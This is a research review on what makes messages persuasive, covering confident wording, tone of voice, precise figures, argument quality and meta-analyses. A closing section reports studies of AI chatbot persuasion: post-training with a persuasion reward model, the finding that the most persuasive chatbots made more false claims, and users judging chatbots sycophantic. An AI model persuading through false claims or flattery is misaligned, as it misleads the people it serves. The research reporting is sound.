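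Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated one of these experiments with 1,018 people, and FORRT's database of replications lists the attempt as failed. Certainty made experts more persuasive (d = 0.28, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.52), the opposite of the original finding. The estimate for non-experts was also positive but not statistically reliable (d = 0.10, −0.10 to 0.34). The intervals overlap so much that the experiment gives no good reason to think certainty helps experts more than non-experts. It is still evidence against the advice that experts should sound unsure to persuade.

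The average of the two estimates is 0.19. With an effect that size, a random reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the unsure version about 55% of the time. The effect in Sah and colleagues' study without feedback was more than twice as large, but the advisers there were either 95% or 30% sure, a far bigger gap than a writer usually creates by deleting "may have". Participants also had almost no other information to use.

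### Tone of voice

A confident voice has an effect of similar size. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) had speakers read a positive review of a television aloud twice without changing the words, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. Other people each heard one recording and rated the television.

The persuasive readings raised these ratings by d = 0.15 in the first experiment, with 713 listeners, and 0.18 in the second, with 1,104. Listeners also thought the speakers sounded more confident. Once Van Zant and Berger adjusted for perceived confidence, the readings had no reliable effect on the ratings, which suggests that they worked by making the speakers sound confident. The adjustment cannot rule out the reverse, that liking the television more made listeners think its reviewer sounded surer. In a later analysis, Van Zant and Berger found that speakers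 trying to persuade spoke louder and varied their volume more.

The experiments on voice suggest that a confident tone still persuades when listeners know the speaker has a motive to persuade them. Some listeners learned that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer of a television, or heard the reviewer admit to wanting to convince them. This made them like the television less, but the confident voice helped about as much as it did for everyone else. Pulford and colleagues, by contrast, expect the confidence heuristic to fail when the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's, as with a used-car dealer who vouches for a car.

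Van Zant and Berger argue that people are more suspicious of confident words than of a confident voice, because anyone can choose to write "definitely", whereas tone of voice seems spontaneous and hard to control. They cite earlier work in which adverts claiming that a product "exceeds your needs" sometimes persuaded people less than adverts claiming that it "meets your needs". If they are right, expressing confidence should persuade less in writing than in speech. But the estimates for voice are no larger than the average for wording that expressed certainty in the restaurant experiment. Sah and colleagues also point to an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) in which written expressions of confidence influenced people more than any other factor, even when they met their adviser face to face.

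### Being unsure and stating a probability

A speaker can express uncertainty in two ways. "I'm not sure, but I think the school meal programme raised attendance" suggests that the speaker may not know much. "There is a 90% chance that the programme raised attendance" describes how strong the evidence is, and a speaker can say it with complete confidence.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and rated the advice or chose between advisers. As in earlier research, people preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When they chose between two advisers, most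 preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked people to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value), although the difference was not always statistically significant.

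These were all forecasts, where certainty would be implausible. People may react differently to uncertainty about facts, which they might expect an expert to know. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, people who saw a number with its uncertainty expressed numerically became less confident in the number, as they should, but did not lose trust in its source. Leaving out the margin of error could therefore still help a writer make readers certain of a particular figure, but it would do much less to make them trust the writer's later figures.

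### Readers who distrust certainty

Some people see great confidence as a sign of less expertise. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with low scores thought highly confident forecasters were more expert, while people with high scores tended to think moderately confident ones were, unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified. They found this pattern in financial advice, product performance and sport.

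This seems to fit the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who think harder rely less on cues. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking liked the overconfident adviser more, and Pulford and colleagues found no reliable relationship between enjoying thinking and being persuaded. These results may be compatible because enjoying thinking is different from doubting one's first impression, which is closer to what the puzzles measure. Someone who enjoys thinking could spend a long time finding reasons to agree with a confident forecast.

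Moderately confident speakers can also be the most credible on average. Psychiatric News describes an experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which mock jurors rated expert witnesses who showed low, medium or high confidence, and found the medium-confidence witnesses the most credible and the low-confidence ones the least. Comparing only two levels of confidence, as most of the studies above do, would not reveal a peak in the middle.

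Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Some even gained by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. This makes sense if people expect an expert to know some things better than others. But a speaker can vary their confidence without knowing which claims deserve more confidence, and listeners could only find that out by checking the claims.

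## Do precise figures add credibility?

Precise figures usually make a speaker seem surer and more competent than round figures do, and they draw listeners' estimates closer to the speaker's. Both effects seem to depend on listeners believing the speaker has a good reason for the extra digits. Experienced negotiators grow suspicious of prices that run to the last cent, and in one series of experiments round percentages changed people's health habits more than precise ones did. Most of the evidence comes from small studies, many of them about prices.

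### Four effects of one number

In *The Price Precision Effect*, Thomas, Simon and Kadiyali found that a nationally representative sample of homeowners were willing to pay more for houses with precise asking prices, such as $364,578, than for houses with round ones, such as $365,000, even though that precise price is about a tenth of one percent lower. The homeowners might have thought the seller had worked out the value carefully, or they might have adjusted from the asking price in smaller steps. The precise price might also have looked smaller than it was. In another of the experiments, participants wrongly judged $395,425 to be less than $395,000.

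Researchers measure these effects with different questions, and a precise figure can help with one and hurt with another.

| Effect | Typical question | Usual result of a more precise figure |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How sure or competent is the speaker? | Higher, except among some experts and sceptics |
| Pull on estimates (anchoring) | What do you think the true value is? | Answers closer to the speaker's figure |
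| Perceived size | How large is this number? | Sometimes smaller |
| Recall | What was the number? | Less accurate answers |

A seller gains if a price looks small, but someone who claims that school meals raised attendance by 5.3% would want the number to look large. Price studies that cannot separate perceived size from credibility are therefore weaker evidence about factual claims. One example is Thomas and colleagues' analysis of sales records from two housing markets, which found that buyers paid more for houses with more precise list prices. Sellers who choose precise prices may also differ from other sellers, for instance in how well they have researched the market.

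### What listeners infer from extra digits

Zhang and Schwarz draw on Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for giving extra digits. The digits can therefore change what listeners believe about things the speaker never mentioned. For example, a speaker would have little reason to report a marathon winner's time to a fraction of a second if the winner had been minutes ahead. In a pilot study, Zhang and Schwarz asked 45 people about two reports of a winner's time, "2 h 48 min" and "2 h 48 min 2.92 s", and 82% thought the more precise report was more likely to mean that the runner-up had finished close behind.

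*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, notes that people tend to hear multiples of five as approximations, even in a phrase like "a 65% chance of rain". A speaker can usually round 52 to 50 without misleading anyone, but reporting 50 as 52 may mislead. Speakers seem to expect listeners to hear round numbers as approximate. Nguyen and colleagues retell the story of an expedition that measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet and reported 29,002 so that nobody would think the team had rounded.

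When people make their own estimates, precision is some evidence of knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates made under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures, and that people were more confident in them. Precision also carried information that people's explicit confidence ratings did not. Zhang and Schwarz cite Yaniv and Foster (1995) among earlier researchers who found that speakers choose finer-grained expressions when they are more confident.

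Listeners may even prefer a narrow range to a wide one at some loss of accuracy, according to a passage from the *Journal of Consumer Research* quoted by Knock Knock, a stationery company. If school meals raised attendance by 4.8%, for example, "between 5% and 6%" would sound more useful than "between 1% and 10%", even though only the wider range is correct. This is compatible with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people do not rate advisers lower for giving a range, because their study compared ranges with single figures, not narrow ranges with wide ones.

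The conversational account also predicts that precision should fail when people doubt the speaker. In their earlier work on units, Zhang and Schwarz found that fine-grained expressions lost their influence once people doubted the speaker's cooperation, expertise or trustworthiness. Four experiments on environmental advertising in *Is the devil in the details?* fit this pattern. Consumers with little scepticism about advertising tended to think a company more competent when its advert contained precise numbers, while highly sceptical consumers were less likely to respond to them. Needless precision may also count against a speaker, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* notes that it can seem pedantic. Two experiments in *Context, precision, and social perception* found that the impression a speaker makes by saying "forty-nine minutes" instead of "around fifty minutes" depends heavily on the setting.

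### Precision as a sign of confidence

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people take precision as a sign of confidence. They showed volunteers answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, such as the length of the Amazon, and asked how confident each person had been. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* reports that volunteers thought people who gave more digits were more confident.

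In a second experiment, 163 people played for money in a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, guessing what items cost. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they received suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who gave more precise figures. The players probably had little else to judge the advisers by, so even a slight impression of competence could have produced a clear preference. Someone who already knows the speaker, or can look up the price, might give precision much less weight.

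A number can seem more exact without having more digits. In *It Seems Factual, But Is It?*, Schindler and Yalch compared round numbers in advertising claims with "sharp", or non-round, ones. Eleven years, unlike ten, doesn't match a familiar unit such as the decade, so a reader has less reason to think someone rounded to it. Wadhwa and Zhang (2015) cite Schindler and Yalch's research as finding that people perceive non-round numbers as more factual.

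### Numbers from people and from computers

Zhang and Schwarz's main experiments measured how strongly a figure influenced people's estimates, which reflects its credibility only indirectly. In the DVD drive experiment, precision made a difference only when the price came from a retailer. When it came from a computer program, people guessed that retailers paid $7.60 less than the round price and $8.10 less than the precise one, so their guesses were slightly further from the precise price, the opposite of the expected effect. But the evidence that precision matters more with a human source is fairly weak, since the test comparing the two effects was only just significant (p < 0.04).

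The other experiments kept a human source and varied whether the detail was relevant. In one, 104 participants, mostly students, learned that LeBron James ranked fifth on a list of 110 basketball players by shooting percentage. Half read that he made 50.2% of his shots, and half read that he made 50%. Everyone then guessed the percentage for the player ranked either 8th or 108th. The table shows the average guesses after Zhang and Schwarz removed nine people who had misunderstood the task or given extreme answers.

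| Player to estimate | After "50.2%" | After "50%" | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th | 47.3% | 41.0% | 1.27 |
| 108th | 27.9% | 32.0% | 0.34, not reliable |

The d of 1.27 is very large partly because guesses varied less after the precise figure, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points compared with 7 after the round one. A final experiment with 70 students tested whether people had simply ignored James's record when judging a much weaker player. The students guessed 42% for the 108th player without any information about James and about 33% with it, whether his figure was precise or round.

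So a precise figure seems to have more influence than a round one only on questions where fine distinctions matter. If the same holds for factual claims, "5.3%" might have more influence than "about 5%" on what a reader expects from the same meal programme in a neighbouring town, but not on what they expect from a different programme in another country.

### When the source is a chatbot

The human and computer conditions in the DVD drive experiment differed in how the number was produced as well as in who supplied it, so the experiment does not show that precision cannot help a machine. The computer program averaged prices from three shops, and averages are rarely round, whoever calculates them. If a shop assistant had averaged three prices and got $29.75, customers would have had just as little reason to think that the last digits meant anything.

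A chatbot is also much more like a speaker than that program was, because it answers questions in sentences and can write "about 5%" in one reply and "5.3%" in another. On the conversational account, precise figures should add credibility if users assume the chatbot chose its level of detail to suit what it knows and what they asked. Users who think of it as a calculator with a fixed number of decimal places would have no reason to assume this.

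Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, tested the effect of precise numbers from AI before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use. In five marketing studies, people evaluated information from an AI more favourably, and were more inclined to act on it, when its numbers were precise. In three of the studies, Kim and colleagues found statistical evidence that precise numbers had this effect by increasing trust. The effect also depended on how accurate the AI's information was and how good the recommended products were. These results suggest that precision can matter even when the source is a machine. But they concern product recommendations, and nobody seems to have repeated the test in a conversation with a current chatbot.

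More recent evidence suggests that people do treat chatbots as speakers with aims. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation decision with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, which implies that they saw the chatbots as shaping their words to please. However, the study did not vary the precision of any number. The chatbots differed from the human advisers in many ways, including how many facts they shared, which is a separate factor from precision. The chatbots also did not change what people gave, even though participants found them more trustworthy.

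### Experts and the last cent

Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, counted 49 published studies on price precision. Every one had found that estimates or offers moved steadily closer to a price as it became more precise, but nearly all of the participants were amateurs. Loschelder and colleagues suspected that experts would react differently, because they know how precise an opening price normally is.

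Researchers have considered two explanations for the effect of precise prices. One is that a precise price makes people think in finer units, so they adjust from it in steps of $50 instead of $500 and end up closer to it. This effect should work on everybody. The other is that precision makes the seller seem competent, an effect that should stop once the precision looks silly.

In their first experiment, 230 amateurs and 223 German estate agents read a detailed listing for a house and gave the highest price they would pay. The asking price had between two and eight precise digits. For amateurs, the maximum rose with every digit. For the agents, the best fit was a curve:

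maximum price in thousands of euros = 481 + 101.3n − 10.55n²

where n is the number of precise digits. Such a curve peaks where n = 101.3 / (2 × 10.55), or at about 4.8 digits. The fitted equations give these values:

| Asking price | Digits | Amateurs | Estate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| €980,000 | 2 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| €981,210 | 5 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| €981,218.37 | 8 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

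An extra €177,000 from amateurs is a large effect for a few digits, but the margin of error is about €86,000 either way, and the number of digits explained only about 6% of the variation in answers. The difference between experts and amateurs is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Loschelder and colleagues tested whether the experts' curve differed in shape from the amateurs', the result fell short of the usual significance level (p = 0.067), as it did in a second experiment with jewellers and a diamond necklace (p = 0.083).

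Later experiments support the pattern among experts. Estate agents who imagined buying a chemical plant would pay €19.6 million on average when the seller asked for €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, and only €19.9 million when the seller asked for €25,748,637. The most precise price therefore did worse than the moderately precise one, even though it didn't include cents. Car salespeople likewise offered less for a used car when the asking price was a figure like €28,162.37 rather than one like €28,170, while mechanics, who know cars but rarely negotiate, did not.

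The salespeople's offers recovered when the seller explained that the odd price came from an expert's appraisal, adjusted for things like inspections and a small scratch. With the explanation, they were willing to pay €23,350 on average, compared with €20,929 without it (d = 0.84), and they rated the seller as more competent. This fits the second explanation, as do the statistical analyses of all the experiments that measured both. However, the appraisal was also a reason to think the car was worth more, and no group in that experiment saw the explanation with a round price. Loschelder and colleagues combined explanations with every level of precision in another experiment, on salary negotiations with 171 recruiters. They conclude from the whole series that high precision backfires with experts unless a rationale makes the speaker seem competent.

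*How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (Frech, Loschelder and Friese, 2019) is a preregistered replication with 400 estate agents. Moderate precision again helped and excessive precision again backfired, whether the agents were negotiating over a house or a motor yacht. General negotiating experience therefore seems enough to make people suspicious of excessive precision, even without special knowledge of what the object is worth. This appears to be the only preregistered replication of any of the precision effects described here, and two of the three researchers also worked on the original study. There seems to be no meta-analysis of whether precise figures make speakers more credible.

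Most people who ask a chatbot a question are closer to the amateurs. A statistician who saw the margin of error in the school meal study might distrust "5.3%" for the same reason an estate agent distrusts a price in cents, but a parent probably would not.

### Round numbers in health messages

Precise numbers don't make messages more persuasive in general. In six experiments, reported in *When Numbers Make You Feel*, Wadhwa and Zhang found that they made health campaigns less persuasive. Participants read, for example, that a vaccine reduced the chance of catching bird flu by either 60.00% or 60.41%, or that obesity caused either 15.00% or 15.29% of deaths.

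| Experiment | People | Outcome | Round | Precise | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Intention to get vaccinated (1 to 9) | 4.92 | 3.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 156 | Unhealthy foods eaten in the next day | 1.90 | 2.65 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 184 | Change in daily glasses of water | +0.55 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 189 | Seconds spent flossing | 58 | 47 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 130 | Intention to get vaccinated (1 to 9) | 5.15 | 4.32 | 0.33 |

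In the remaining experiment, round numbers increased vaccination intentions only among people who had just recalled a time when following their feelings was right. Wadhwa and Zhang explain the results through fluency, arguing that round numbers are easier to process, which makes the threat feel more vivid and people more worried. If so, fluency and precision can work against each other, and changing "5%" to "5.3%" makes a figure slightly more authoritative but slightly harder to process.

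The evidence is fragile, though. Most of the results were only just significant. The flossing result lost significance when Wadhwa and Zhang included one extreme participant, and the result of experiment 6 was not quite significant. If the true effect were d = 0.4, an experiment with 50 people per group, like the first, would find a significant result only about half the time, so it is a little surprising that almost all the experiments did. In experiments 2 and 3, the messages changed what people reported doing over the next day but did not reliably change what they had said they intended to do. And "60.00%" is an odd choice of round number, because its two decimal zeros suggest a precise measurement. Participants in a separate check rated it as less precise than "60.41%", but still above the middle of the scale.

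Wadhwa and Zhang also asked 80 people how confident the source of each message seemed, and found no difference between round and precise versions. A sample that small can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.6 or larger. Wadhwa and Zhang suggest another reason why their result conflicts with that of Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues. The precise answers in the earlier study came from an individual, whereas the health statistics came from television news or had no particular source, and readers may infer confidence only when they can picture someone choosing the number. A chatbot's answer, unlike an anonymous poster, has an identifiable source.

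Precision may also make a benefit seem smaller. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Consumers Prefer Round Numbers Even When the Specific Number Is Better News* (2020) draws on research by Gaurav Jain to predict that people would think a hypothetical coronavirus vaccine less effective at "91.27%" than at "90%". Perceived size cannot easily explain Wadhwa and Zhang's results, because 60 people rated their vaccine figures, 60.00% and 60.41%, as about equally high.

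### Remembering the number

Nguyen and colleagues' preregistered experiment on news stories is the largest in this area. Its 1,047 participants read three short stories containing six key numbers, either precise (41,282 applicants) or round (40,000). They recalled the numbers and used them to estimate something new, such as the percentage of applicants who got a place. An answer counted as correct if it came within 10% of the value based on the precise numbers, so readers who saw round numbers started at a disadvantage.

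| Task | Correct after round numbers | Correct after precise numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the numbers | 68% | 49% |
| Estimating something new | 60% | 27% |

Some errors were huge, such as remembering 40,108 as 4,000 or 400,000. Readers of round numbers also made fewer mistakes when calculating with the numbers they remembered, which helps explain why their advantage was larger for estimates. Participants didn't rate the stories' credibility, but a writer who wants people to remember a figure and reason from it later may do better to round it.

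In a follow-up survey, Nguyen and colleagues asked people to advise a newspaper editor on how far to round numbers in the thousands, millions and billions. About 80% thought that two or three leading digits, as in "5.3 million" or "5.25 million", balanced precision and readability well.

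## How much does a better argument add?

Strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones, by about two-fifths of a standard deviation on average. Adding evidence has a similar effect and rarely backfires. But researchers usually decide which arguments are strong by asking what readers think of them, and the weak arguments they use are often terrible. A writer who improves an ordinary argument would probably gain less than this average, especially if readers don't notice the improvement.

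### How researchers make an argument strong or weak

Many experiments on argument quality use a set of eighteen short arguments from Petty and Cacioppo's research. All of them support a "senior comprehensive exam" that students would have to pass to graduate. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) describes them in detail. One of the nine strong arguments is that undergraduates' grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced such an exam, and by only 8% at comparable universities without one. One of the nine weak arguments is that the exam would make students more anxious.

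Experimenters can also change how closely students read, for instance by telling them that the exam will start at their own university next year or that it is ten years away. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that students' attitudes depended mainly on argument quality when the exam would affect them, and mainly on the source's expertise when it would not.

To choose the arguments, researchers ask a separate group of people to think carefully about each one and list their thoughts. They call an argument "strong" if these thoughts are mostly favourable and "weak" if they are mostly unfavourable. O'Keefe objects that this defines strength by the effect the experiments are supposed to test, and compares the usual finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, the researchers would conclude that the arguments weren't strong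 or the readers weren't careful.

The definition is especially a problem when comparing the effects of arguments and cues, because people's first reactions may depend on cues as well as reasons. Petty and colleagues' strong arguments contained statistics and data, while their weak ones contained quotations, personal opinions and examples. Readers who liked the Duke argument may have seen the value of comparing universities with and without the exam, or they may have been impressed by "31%".

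The weak arguments are also worse than most arguments people meet in practice. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders, 2020) examined the weak arguments in published studies. Some mentioned less attractive consequences than the strong arguments did, some mentioned consequences irrelevant to the participants, and some were arguments against the proposal. Replacing an argument against a proposal with a good argument for it should make a large difference, but few writers have that much room for improvement.

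### A test that isn't circular

A better test needs a standard of argument quality that does not depend on readers' reactions. O'Keefe suggests taking one from argumentation theory, the study of what makes reasoning good or bad. The test should also vary one kind of fault at a time, because Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments differ in several ways, including how relevant the evidence is and whether its source has something to gain. It should also cover more than one topic. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens, in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, used 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences, and asked 235 people without training in argumentation how far they accepted the claims.

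*A Normative And Empirical Approach* reports two studies that judge arguments by a standard that doesn't depend on whether readers find them convincing. In the first, two judges checked Petty and Cacioppo's eighteen arguments against a list of critical questions, such as whether something else could plausibly explain the rise in grades. The answers counted against weak arguments 25% of the time and strong arguments 3% of the time. So the arguments that readers found convincing were also better by this standard, as O'Keefe had expected.

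The second study relied on a distinction from Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*. An argument can be good because the proposal is likely to have the promised effect, or because that effect would be desirable. Petty and Cacioppo's experiments had mixed the two. The researchers therefore kept the benefits of an oral graduation exam the same and weakened only the evidence that the exam would bring them about:

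| Promised benefit | Better evidence | Worse evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grades | Grades rose 34% at a university with the exam | The same, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials |
| Better teaching | The Ministry of Education reports an improvement | A teacher at a university with the exam reports an improvement |
| Higher starting salaries | Examples from two universities | One example, from a hotel and catering school |

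Sixty Dutch students each read one version. The worse evidence made no reliable difference to their attitudes, even among those who expected to take the exam. With 30 students for each kind of evidence (15 per version), the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.7 or more, so it does not rule out an effect of the usual size. The thoughts the students listed after reading are more informative. Only two of the 302 concerned the weaknesses in the evidence.

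Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied both kinds of quality and found a similar pattern. Readers were more persuaded when the promised consequences were more desirable, but not when they were more probable, regardless of how involved the readers were. If this is typical, much of the persuasive value of a "better argument" comes from promising people something they want. Someone writing about school meals might be more persuasive by claiming that the meals improve exam results as well as attendance than by ruling out other causes of the rise in attendance.

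### The number of arguments

People can also judge a message by how many arguments it contains. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain that people may learn from experience that longer, more detailed messages are usually more compelling, and then treat length as a sign of strength without weighing what the message says.

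Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by giving students three or nine arguments for the exam, either strong or weak. According to a Japanese-language summary, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, they matched the strong and weak arguments on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand, which makes fluency a less likely explanation. Students who thought the exam was ten years away responded to the number of arguments but not to their quality. Students who thought it would start the next year responded to quality. The number had no overall effect on them, because adding strong arguments made them more favourable and adding weak ones made them less so. The title of a more recent paper by Obermaier and Koch (2024), *The paradox of argument strength*, also refers to weak arguments undermining strong ones.

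An earlier experiment gave a different result for inattentive readers. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion*, had students read two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable person. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's results if the arguments were reasonably good. But those who expected to discuss a different topic responded only to the person's likability. Perhaps inattentive readers use whichever cue stands out most, and likability stood out more than the difference between two arguments and six.

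A message that makes many claims may persuade careful readers by giving them more reasons to agree, and careless readers because they treat the number of claims as a sign that the message is right. But if the extra claims are poor, they will put careful readers off.

Arguments may also have an advantage that most of these experiments would miss because they measure attitudes only a few minutes after people read a message. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo propose that attitudes formed by thinking about arguments last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed from cues.

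### From one message to the next

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) provide the broadest comparison of ways to make a message more persuasive. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, which included 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis covered one choice a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or include more evidence. The effects are differences between two versions of a message in their influence on beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, so an effect can be small even when both versions persuade well.

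O'Keefe and Hoeken report correlations (r), which convert to Cohen's d when the two groups are the same size:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The median effect was r = 0.10, or d = 0.20. Detecting an effect of that size reliably takes about 780 participants, but the median study had 161. As in the research on repetition, selective publication may have inflated these averages.

The effects also varied widely between messages. Humour, for example, made messages more persuasive by an average of d = 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.36. That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. Someone planning a particular advert needs to know how much a joke would help in that advert, which could be much more or much less than average. A prediction interval estimates this range:

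average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the standard error of the average, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t is a multiplier of roughly 2. A confidence interval leaves out τ. With enough studies, SE shrinks towards zero and the confidence interval narrows around the average, but the prediction interval stays wide because some jokes really work better than others. For humour, the prediction interval runs from −0.63 to 1.15, so a joke could help a great deal or do considerable harm.

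The table gives both intervals, converted to d, for several choices. The last column is a rough estimate of how often each change would make a new message less persuasive, assuming the effects follow a bell curve.

| Change | Average d | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence | 0.46 | 0.37 to 0.56 | 0.08 to 0.86 | 1% |
| Strong instead of weak arguments | 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.56 | −0.17 to 0.97 | 8% |
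| Vivid instead of dull presentation | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.43 | −0.34 to 0.98 | 17% |
| Naming the source of information | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.23 to 0.52 | 20% |
| Faster speech | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 | −0.84 to 1.14 | 39% |
| More intense language | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.16 | −0.40 to 0.47 | 43% |

The estimate for argument strength comes from 13 effects in a 2015 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter. It is an overall average, and the elaboration likelihood model predicts a larger effect among careful readers than among careless ones. Strong arguments would occasionally do worse than weak ones, which is surprising if researchers chose the strong arguments for being convincing. Evidently, an argument that convinced one group of readers does not always convince another.

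Only two of the 30 prediction intervals exclude zero. One is for more evidence, and the other is for "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique that briefly confuses people with an odd phrase and then restates the offer.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found little sign that picking the right audience or setting makes the effects larger or more consistent. In the single condition where each message choice worked best, the effect was typically only 0.06 higher in r, for instance 0.17 instead of 0.11. They had enough data to check this for only half of the choices, though, and subtler conditions might matter more. Nobody seems to have tested whether a message with several of these features gains the sum of their separate benefits, so a writer can't safely add the effects together.

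### Comparing arguments with cues

The wide prediction intervals are a reason for caution about the cue experiments too. Many of those used only one restaurant review, one television or one DVD drive, so they cannot show how much the effect would vary with another message. Confident wording does not help in every advert. *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) describes earlier studies, including one with eight cosmetics claims, in which adverts saying a product "always" works were no more persuasive than adverts saying it works "in most cases".

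Intense language offers the fairest comparison with argument quality, because O'Keefe and Hoeken measured both against the same broad set of outcomes. Intense language added almost nothing, and its confidence interval lies entirely below the one for strong arguments. But it is only loosely related to expressed confidence. For example, "this may be a catastrophe" is intense but tentative, while "attendance certainly rose a little" is confident but mild.

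The other comparisons are less direct. Repeating a statement and strengthening an argument have nearly the same effect size (d), but the repetition experiments mostly asked about trivia that people had no opinion about. Moving someone's view of a graduation exam by the same fraction of a standard deviation may be much harder. The table below therefore groups the main estimates by outcome instead of ranking them by size. A positive number means the first version had more influence.

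| Change | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|
| Strong instead of weak arguments | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.39 |
| More instead of less evidence | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.46 |
| More instead of less intense language | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour | 0.04 |
| Repeated instead of new statement | How true the statement seems | 0.37 |
| Legible instead of faint colour | Whether people judge the statement true | 0.13; a later study found no effect |
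| Certain instead of unsure review | How far the review persuades readers | 0.28 for experts; 0.10, not reliable, for others |
| Confident instead of normal voice | Rating of a television | 0.15 and 0.18 |
| Adviser who is 95% instead of 30% sure, with no feedback | Movement towards the adviser's estimate | About 0.5 |
| Precise instead of round price from a retailer | Closeness of people's estimates to the price | 0.82, from a small sample |
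| Precise instead of round health statistic | Health intentions and habits | −0.29 to −0.47 |

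## Do AI persuaders win by style or by what they claim?

AI persuaders seem to succeed mainly because of what they claim. In large experiments on political opinions, chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. In an experiment on conspiracy theories, chatbots lost about two-thirds of their effect when they had to argue without evidence. Emphatic words such as "completely" may help a little, but they do not explain why AI out-persuaded champion debaters. The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. It is unclear whether people respond to the reasons in a long list of claims or just to its length.

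### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, a model tried to persuade a participant of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

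The team varied the models' size, their prompts (the instructions a model receives), the information the models had about the participant, and their post-training. Post-training is further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
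| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.26, not reliable | 7.3 |

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in relative terms, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. Personal information added much less, although many people fear it would make AI especially manipulative.

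Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no reliable difference. The second method was a simple persuasion optimizer. It used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to persuade most. According to the preprint, this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

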